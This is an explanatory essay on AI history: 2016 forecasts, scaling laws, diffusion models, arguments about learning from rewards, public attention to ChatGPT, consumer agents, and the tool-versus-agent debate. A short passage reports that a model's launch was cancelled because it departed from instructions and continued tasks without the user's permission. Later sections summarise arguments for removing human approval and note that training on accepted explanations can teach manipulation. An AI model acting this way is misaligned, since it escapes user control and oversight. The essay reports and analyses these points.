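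By the 2023 survey, AI had already done several of the tasks, so the answers were no longer much of a forecast. The survey still asked how many years those tasks would take, which pushed some answers later than they should have been. This may partly explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates in 2023. The comparison with their 2022 survey is more informative because the questions were identical. Over those 14 months, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier.

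The 2023 survey also added seven tasks, most of them long pieces of computer work, such as building a website that takes payments, fixing a security flaw or replicating a machine learning study. Researchers thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build the payment site by 2028. The 2016 list had almost no tasks like these, apart from telephone banking.

### Did labs simply lose interest in games?

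The researchers in 2016 forecast what a well-resourced lab *could* do within a year, but Levermore could only count what labs had publicly done. By 2023 the largest labs had mostly turned from games to language models, so a game milestone might have been feasible for years without any lab demonstrating it.

Angry Birds is the best candidate. Researchers gave it a 90% chance within ten years, and each shot produces a clear score to learn from. Zhang and colleagues note that no large organisation seemed to have made a serious attempt, and that academic teams with modest computing power won the annual competition in most years. The competition's organisers instead thought the task was not yet feasible, because deep learning was poorly suited to it when the system had only video to learn from.

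In reply to a reader, Levermore made a rough guess that if top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of these four tasks: Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes, laundry, and Go with little practice. Two more successes would have brought the game and robot group to three, still one behind the generative group.

A lack of testing had also held down the earlier count of achieved language tasks. At the start of 2022, Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 tasks as achieved, both of them games (poker and Atari). They thought existing language models could perhaps already write the history essay or answer the factual questions, but they knew of nobody who had checked. ChatGPT then let millions of people try such tasks. Some of the apparent jump between the two counts therefore reflects wider testing.

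Loss of interest is a weaker explanation for the games that limit practice. According to estimates in the survey's notes, AlphaGo had played around a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The original Atari agent needed hundreds of hours of play, but the task allowed 20 minutes. The agents of the 2010s succeeded through enormous amounts of practice, so meeting these targets required a different kind of learning. The robot tasks had a separate difficulty, since a robot folding real shirts can't get years of practice in a day.

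Neglect of games also explains only half of the reversal, the later-than-expected arrival of game-playing. It cannot explain why Python code and open-ended answers arrived at least three years before the date by which researchers had given them a 50% chance of arriving.

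## 2018–2022: why predicting text and images scaled first

Language models could write Python code and give open-ended answers earlier than forecast in 2016. OpenAI made its language models about 1,500 times larger between 2018 and 2020, and the range of tasks they could do grew with their size.

### From GPT-2 to the scaling laws

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters and needed further training on labelled examples for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues tried leaving that step out. They collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the text. To give it a task, they wrote the beginning of a document that the answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for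 "too long; didn't read") after a news article.

On questions about a passage, GPT-2 did at least as well as three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. But its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly in another test. The smallest of the four models in the study got no more than 1% of those questions right, so limited size seemed to be a large part of the problem.

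Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much size mattered. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. For each one they recorded the loss L, the average of −log p over the correct tokens in text held back from training. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

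- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the computing used, in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day)

By the first formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of 2.30, meaning it typically gives the correct token a probability of 10%. With 175 billion parameters, the loss is 1.60 and the probability is 20%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing, because 2 to the power 1/0.050 is about a million.

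The curves must also flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore adds to the loss formula a constant that scale cannot remove. It treats the law as a fit to particular experiments, not a theorem.

The curves let laboratories predict the result of a large training run before paying for it. Engineers could train a series of small models, draw a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes, and read off roughly what loss a model trained with a hundred times more compute would reach. They could also decide in advance how to divide the compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of text as only C^0.27, so ten times more compute should go towards a model 5.4 times larger, trained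 on 1.9 times as much text. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

In 2022 DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate, whereas an earlier study had advised growing parameters faster. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times larger by training on far more text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of small models and its omission of the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Laboratories had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, but the larger models still improved.

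### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss continued to follow Kaplan and colleagues' power law for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the range they had fitted, with only a slight departure.

The largest model could often pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given a few dozen English sentences with French translations, it would translate the next English sentence into French. On the factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, it scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with examples. About 80 people tried to tell its 200-word news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

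The loss curves did not predict which abilities would appear. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right when shown examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got less than 10%, even though loss fell smoothly between the two sizes. GPT-3 still could not spell words backwards, and it did badly at judging whether one sentence implied another.

### Image generators

Through most of the 2010s, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. By the end of 2018, Nvidia's StyleGAN could produce convincing portraits of people who did not exist. But training had to keep two competing networks in balance and often failed. The generator could also learn to make a few kinds of picture very well and leave out the rest of the variety in the training images, because it was trained only to produce images that the other network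 would classify as real.

Diffusion replaced the opponent with a fixed target. In the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020, each training step mixes random noise ε into a real picture, and the network estimates the noise. Training then reduces

‖ε − estimated ε‖²

The program added the noise itself, so it has the right answer for every pixel. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI used diffusion to beat the best adversarial networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

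Training on captioned images let people ask for a particular picture by describing it. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. OpenAI's first DALL·E, released the same month, worked much like a language model. It turned pictures into tokens and predicted them after the caption's tokens.

Later systems mostly used diffusion. At each step, the network estimates the noise both with and without the caption, and the program exaggerates the difference:

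estimate = without + w × (with − without)

Setting w above 1 makes the picture fit the caption better but somewhat reduces variety. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August 2022, needed less computing because it worked on a compressed version of the picture. For an image 512 pixels square, this meant handling 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

### The data already existed

Text and image generators both learned from material people had published for other reasons. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, then added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's collection. Any laboratory could reuse such an archive for its next model.

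An agent that learns by trial and error has to generate its own training data. OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of years of simulated play, and the data was of little use outside Dota 2. Nobody had an archive of people's clicks and keystrokes comparable to the text and images online, which is partly why OpenAI paid crowdworkers for demonstrations for its Universe project.

A language model in pre-training also sees the same text however badly it predicts, whereas an agent with a bad policy collects bad data. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that pre-training on stored text spares language models much of the exploration that held back earlier agents. People have already done a great deal of trial and error, and text records many of the results.

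### Counting the bits

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. According to Analytics India Magazine, the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. He was comparing how much feedback each method provides. In a 2019 talk, LeCun said that reinforcement learning provides "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting one part of the data from another provides still more.

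A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded or failed provides at most 1 bit of information on average. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a success provides about 10 bits because it is so unlikely, while a failure provides only 0.0014 bits because it is expected. The average is 0.011 bits per attempt, regardless of how many thousands of tokens each attempt took.

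| Success rate | Information per attempt | Tokens generated per bit, at 10,000 tokens an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | about 880,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | about 120,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | about 21,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 10,000 |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model gets per token from training text and from reinforcement learning. A token of text can supply at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick it out from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pre-training. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning supplied less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord's rough guess is less than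 1 bit per million tokens.

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, reached a similar conclusion in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, which comes to 5.3 million bits at one bit per attempt. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, about 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, or roughly a dozen novels, would carry the same amount of information.

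These figures describe language models from after 2022. They fit the earlier game agents less well because many Atari games award points throughout, and AlphaZero's search gave it a detailed target at every move. The arithmetic applies best to tasks like those on the web, where often only the final result counts.

Agents can also learn more from failure. Peng (2019), in *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, describes how Abbeel, the co-author of the diffusion paper, replied to LeCun by pointing to hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. If a robot arm misses its target and leaves a block somewhere else, the attempt becomes a successful example of putting the block there. This multiplies the useful feedback, but it suits tasks in which almost any outcome could have been the goal. It is less suited to booking a flight, because a half-completed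 booking teaches an agent little about completing one.

### One objective, many tasks

Prediction also trained many skills at once. Radford and colleagues described a general system as one that estimates p(output | input, task), and pointed out that a single piece of text can express the task, the input and the output. Some of the web pages they trained on gave a French sentence followed by its English meaning in brackets, so a model that learned to predict the bracketed words was learning to translate.

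GPT-2 learned to translate French into English, though poorly, without anyone setting out to teach it. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from its training data, which left only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on a standard measure of French-to-English translation, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations.

Training with rewards in games produced no such by-products. According to Ord, DeepMind hoped that training an agent on one Atari game would help it learn others, but found that it usually hindered this learning. The two families therefore differed largely in breadth.

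### Some bits are worth more than others

The volume of data and feedback does not fully explain why text produced general abilities before video did. An hour of video contains far more information than an hour's reading, and LeCun's 2019 talk used future video frames as its example of prediction. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out that text and video are both abundant online, yet language models had a wide practical effect while video generation remained mostly entertainment.

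Speech provides a closer comparison, since it contains the same language as text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) found that the language skills of models trained on raw audio improved up to a thousand times more slowly with added computing power than those of models trained on text. A recording also includes the speaker's accent, the pace and the noise of the room, and the model has to predict those too. Text contains little beyond what the writer chose to put down. The kind of information in the data therefore matters as well as the amount.

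Reinforcement learning has an advantage in that a reward, though it carries very little information, is entirely about whether the attempt succeeded. Much of the information in a web page concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment, which Ord acknowledges is of little value. Brown and colleagues likewise listed GPT-3's equal weighting of every token in training as a limitation.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how much this helps. They took a language model that already solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems and let training adjust only a handful of numbers. They compared reinforcement learning on right or wrong answers with training the model to imitate worked solutions:

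| Numbers adjusted | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that over repeated attempts, whatever helps the model succeed consistently coincides with reward, while incidental differences cancel out. A model that imitates a solution cannot separate the reasoning from the phrasing, so it has to store both. The result probably depends on the model used, a Qwen model whose pre-training data may have included similar problems.

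The experiment is good evidence that a few bits of well-chosen information can greatly improve a capable model, but it started with a model that could already read the questions and solve three-quarters of them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning can supply the small correction such a model needs, but not the vast amount of information needed to learn language from scratch. The essay uses the same reasoning to explain why adding parameters helped language models more than it helped the older game agents, which received too little feedback to make use of a larger network.

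The information an agent gets from each attempt also depends on how often it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time gets nearly 90 times as much as one that succeeds once in 1,000. In Go, self-play kept agents near that ideal rate from the start, because two equal players each win about half their games. Pre-training later had a similar effect on tasks that have no opponent.

Reinforcement learning can also give rewards before a task ends. Engineers can give partial credit, although it is hard to design good scores for unfinished work. *RLP* (2025) gives a reward at every token, based on how much a model's reasoning improved its prediction of the next token. But these rewards depend on existing text, the same resource that made prediction work.

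### Whether the order was inevitable

With the methods of the time, agents trained from scratch on rewards were very unlikely to gain broad abilities before language models did. Two OpenAI systems allow a rough comparison. OpenAI used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing to train OpenAI Five, which could play one game, Dota, with 17 heroes. GPT-3 took about 3,600, according to a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues of six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI Five thus had roughly a fifth of GPT-3's computing, but even with five times as much, training on Dota would not have taught it unrelated skills such as translating French.

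The order depended on circumstances that could have been different. People had spent two decades putting text and captioned pictures online, and from 2017 the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, made it efficient to train on them. If there had been excellent simulators of office work and little digital text, useful agents might have come first. The mechanisms also don't rule out narrow agents, which came first wherever a fast simulator and a clear score existed.

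These arguments are weakest at explaining the years between GPT-3 and dependable agents. GPT-3 probably failed at long tasks too often to learn much from rewards, but the arithmetic does not show how capable a model had to be before that changed, or when laboratories would try training one this way. In 2020, Brown and colleagues already expected prediction alone to reach its limits. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, and wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal.

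## 2022–2026: how generative models took public attention

The public noticed a game-playing agent before it noticed generative models, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Google, which owned DeepMind, reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams of the games and that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. The YouTube broadcast of the first game peaked at just 99,896 viewers, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

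Some of this interest was in Go rather than AI. Google reported that Americans searched for the rules and for Go boards, and that sales of boards surged in Korea. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of thirty years of news articles, found that AI coverage had already begun to rise steeply in late 2009, before the match. A later study of American and British newspapers found that coverage declined after 2018.

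### From image generators to ChatGPT

In 2022, people outside the field began making pictures with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion by typing a description. ChatGPT followed on 30 November, when OpenAI put a chatbot descended from GPT-3 on a free web page. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, counted tweets in 14 languages about each tool up to 2 May 2023:

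| Tool | Output | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Text | 4,377,000 |
| Midjourney | Images | 899,000 |
| Stable Diffusion | Images | 572,000 |
| DALL·E | Images | 411,000 |
| GPT-3 | Text | 371,000 |
| Craiyon | Images | 85,000 |

ChatGPT had been available for only five months by then, yet about 64% of all the tweets in the collection mentioned it.

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023. OpenAI counts weekly users, which gives lower numbers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026 (*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). More than 100 million people and business users now pay for it.

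In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, including people who used its models through other companies' services (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. This was about seven months later than OpenAI had projected, because growth slowed in the autumn of 2025. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) attributes the slowdown to a poorly received model and stronger competition. Google's Gemini app also has a billion users, but that is a monthly count, so it is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one.

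### News coverage and searches

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, all published within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it, a factor of 6.4, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The exact increase is uncertain because they found the articles through Google Search, which may favour newer pages. On most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

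*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) charts Google searches for "AI" and a random sample of tweets about AI. Both are fairly flat until around December 2022, then climb rapidly.

Online news coverage of ChatGPT took off in January and February 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Around then, the news site BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* dates the peak to 7 and 8 February, around the time of Microsoft's announcement. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in coverage, which had several possible causes in those first months.

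But coverage was growing before Microsoft and Google made those announcements. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, found that coverage rose sharply from 4 December, plateaued, and then grew almost steadily from 4 January. The announcements probably made the peak higher. In GDELT's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, searches for ChatGPT followed nearly the same curve as news coverage, so these data cannot show whether reporters were creating public interest or responding to it.

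### Why ChatGPT and not an earlier system

The counts show when generative models gained public attention. The reasons can only be inferred, but comparisons with earlier systems show that some possible reasons are not enough on their own to explain it.

The most obvious reason is that anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT. GPT-3 came from the same line of models, but in 2020 OpenAI offered it mainly to developers, who had to apply for access. Tweets about GPT-3 averaged about 11,000 a month over almost three years, compared with about 875,000 a month for ChatGPT. Access to image generators was limited at first too. "Invite" was one of the words that most distinguished tweets from before ChatGPT, which Murayama and colleagues attribute to these early limits on DALL·E and Midjourney.

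Access can't be the whole reason, though. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which made it easier to use than GPT-3. Craiyon, a free image generator on the web, attracted only 85,000 tweets in about a year, although that count may be too low because many people knew it by its old name, DALL·E mini. OpenAI also let the public play against its Dota 2 agent in 2019, but the agent interested only people who already played Dota, and they played about 7,000 games against it.

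People also shared what ChatGPT wrote. Murayama and colleagues extracted 507,714 exchanges with it from screenshots on Twitter. This sharing clearly helped to spread interest, but it doesn't explain why text overtook images. Pictures are at least as easy to share as conversations, yet the image generators together drew fewer than half as many tweets as ChatGPT.

Another common explanation is that language and art seem distinctively human, but the news as a whole did not become more inclined to describe AI in human terms after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences that described AI as thinking, speaking or doing something similar. The number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 after the launch, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. Some reporting did treat chatbots as people, such as a New York Times story about Bing's chatbot wanting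 to be alive.

Better evidence that people found the system useful comes from Murayama and colleagues, who sorted about 6,500 of the shared exchanges by purpose. About 36% resembled web searches, 26% asked for a personal or subjective answer, and 22% asked for help with business or creative work. Only 6% were conversation for its own sake. People chose which exchanges to post, so the sample probably includes more jokes and surprises than ordinary use did.

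Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasise usefulness. They suggest that ChatGPT attracted more discussion than DALL·E because more jobs involve writing than making images, because machine-written text is harder to recognise, and because Microsoft's backing gave it credibility. They consider these reasons likely but did not test them. They did test who took part, using 3.8 million tweets from ChatGPT's first two months. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join early and to be positive, while people in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because of these newcomers, rather than because the early enthusiasts changed their minds. This fits the idea that people paid attention to a system that could affect their own work. Journalists were among those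 people, and Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Columbia Journalism Review that this might partly explain the volume of coverage.

The comparisons suggest that public attention depended on combining open access with broad usefulness. GPT-3 had much of that usefulness but was not openly accessible. Anyone could use Craiyon, but it only made pictures. Most people could watch AlphaGo play, but they had no access to game agents like it and no use for them.

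### Money and everyday use

Corporate investment in AI rose later than public attention did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, global corporate investment in AI reached $361 billion in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. It fell to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, then recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and rose to $582 billion in 2025. These totals include mergers and share offerings, so they move with financial markets as well as with interest in AI.

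Generative AI companies received $171 billion in private investment in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before and nearly half of all private investment in AI. This category does not separate generative models from agents well, because companies like OpenAI sell both chatbots and agents built on the same models.

The gap between generative models and agents is clearer in figures on use. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people using it weekly in six surveyed countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Among organisations surveyed in 2025, 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, but in almost every function fewer than 10% had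 deployed agents.

### Laws written around 2023

Lawmakers were writing rules for AI while chatbots dominated the news. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public. They cover topics including illegal content, training data and the labelling of generated material.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The version adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 50 requires companies to mark generated sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The Act has no equivalent chapter on agents, such as software that spends a user's money.

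The EU AI Act also covers agents. It defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and its ability to influence its surroundings, and it requires human oversight of high-risk uses. An annex lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors regulators can consider when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. ChatGPT's influence on the Act is easy to exaggerate, because EU governments were discussing general-purpose AI before its launch, but the timing still suggests that public attention affected which systems received detailed rules first. Proposals specifically about agents came later. By July 2026, PYMNTS was reporting that Delaware had proposed a legal framework for them.

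### Agents reach the public

Agents began to draw more attention in 2025, at first mostly from programmers and investors. That November, Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion.

A chart from METR, a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, then brought the subject to a wider audience. It plots the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A long Indian Express article in 2026 described investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or running out. In the article, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said METR's measurements had "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley's AI community. MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. As it became better known, people cited it as evidence about job losses and the arrival of human-level AI, although its tasks come only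 from programming and AI research.

Even so, most people had no agent of their own until Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Given a goal, Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel or negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something.

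Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that more than 10 million people had started using Muse in about six weeks (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Shopping was the most common use. About a quarter of users used it every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. It reached first place in the US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT.

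This early success supports the view that agents had received less attention because ordinary people had nothing to try. But it could have other causes, because Meta could offer Muse through WhatsApp to people who already used its apps, and by 2026 hundreds of millions of people were used to typing requests to an AI. Agents also need other businesses to cooperate, which chatbots mostly don't. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, as NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026) notes, so the agent cannot shop at one of the largest online stores.

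On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. At a briefing on the agents, the company said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Muse's 10 million users in October were less than 1% of that. Consumer agents now attract public attention, but chatbots remain the form of AI that most users know.

The behaviour of agents has also become news. OpenAI cancelled the debut of its model GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference in 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had too often departed from its instructions and continued tasks without asking the user's permission.

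### Attention is not the same as concern

People can use AI and read about it constantly without considering it a major national problem. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about how they expected AI to develop that year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. AI Digest asked them to forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025.

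The share was then about 0.4%. The median forecast was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, according to the research group Epoch AI, which helped analyse the survey. Some who gave much higher forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge of concern. Epoch AI's analyst suspected that many others had simply picked a round number.

The same forecasters, though enthusiastic about AI, underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. At the same time, very few Americans ranked AI above problems such as the economy, though someone can be quite worried about AI and still name another problem. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to predict public opinion again for 2026.

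## 2012–2023: arguments over whether predictors would become agents

In the decade before ChatGPT, a small group of researchers and writers argued about whether advanced AI would give advice or take actions. They were mostly concerned with safety, but their arguments also implied views about which kind of system people would build first and whether it would turn into the other kind.

### Tool AI

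In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He objected to its assumption that such an AI would be an agent with goals, arguing that most software doesn't work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it.

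Karnofsky described the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries the action out. His argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence probably involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.
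2. If so, programmers can separate the scoring from the execution.
3. They can then replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report.
4. Nearly all existing software runs this way or easily could.

He concluded that a tool should be the default picture of general AI, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He was not highly confident in the first step.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that AI would have to improve itself and so become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that AI would have to act in order to collect data, and he replied that it could recommend what to collect. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, and he said this called for security measures to stop them. As a forecaster, he conceded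 a good deal with this last reply, because he accepted that competition might produce agents even if tools were just as intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a planner and an agent would look much the same inside, since both need a model of the world and a way to search for good plans. He also argued that reporting a plan to people was harder than it sounded. A chess program could explain its move by printing a search tree with billions of positions, but nobody could check the explanation. If programmers reward the system for explanations that people understand and accept, they train it to influence what people believe.

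Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that requires their input, but programmers include a human decision only where it is worth the delay. This is the strongest point in the exchange for predicting what companies would build, because it makes the choice between tool and agent depend on whether human input is worth the delay.

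People used early language models much as Karnofsky expected. The models produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Karnofsky relied on programmers being able to replace execution with a report, but they can also turn a report back into execution, for example by sending a model's output to a web browser. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, adds that a planner might recommend this itself. The planner's owner has one especially capable resource, the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act.

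### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. One of the two reasons was economic. Customers want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and a person who has to approve each action slows the system down.

Suppose a program takes nine minutes to plan a trip and a person takes one minute to check it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, planning takes about five seconds, and removing the person saves 92% of the time. There is therefore more to gain from removing the person as the AI improves.

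People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The second reason is that agents should also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data and computations learns more efficiently. Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which a machine part fails. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen tests to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten. AlphaGo's improvement through self-play shows a similar benefit on a larger scale.

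Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. This is a large assumption in practice, because data from trial and error is hard to collect.

In the learning argument, Gwern also uses "action" more broadly than usual, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to process and an algorithm's choice of training examples. Both can improve a system that has no contact with the outside world, and an image classifier that chooses its own training pictures is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. These examples support giving learning systems more choices, but they do not show that a system must pursue goals in the world to become intelligent.

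GPT-3 was harder for the theory to explain, because it became the broadest system of its time by learning from a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. The essay partly allows for this, since prediction could come first and control later if, as it says, reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

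The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, repeats it for language models, arguing that laboratories are making them into agents because users want agents. The pressure to let them act without approval is weaker where mistakes are serious and checks are quick, which is why Meta's Muse still asks for confirmation before it buys anything.

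### Drexler's services

In January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general AI might arrive as a collection of services instead of a single agent. He called this comprehensive AI services.

He observed that AI research consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, which AI can automate one at a time. Once AI has automated most of them, he argued, the resulting system can develop a new service whenever someone needs one. Society would then have general intelligence in the sense that matters, the ability to get any task done, although no single system would have to pursue goals of its own. An all-purpose agent would add little, so there would be little reason to build one.

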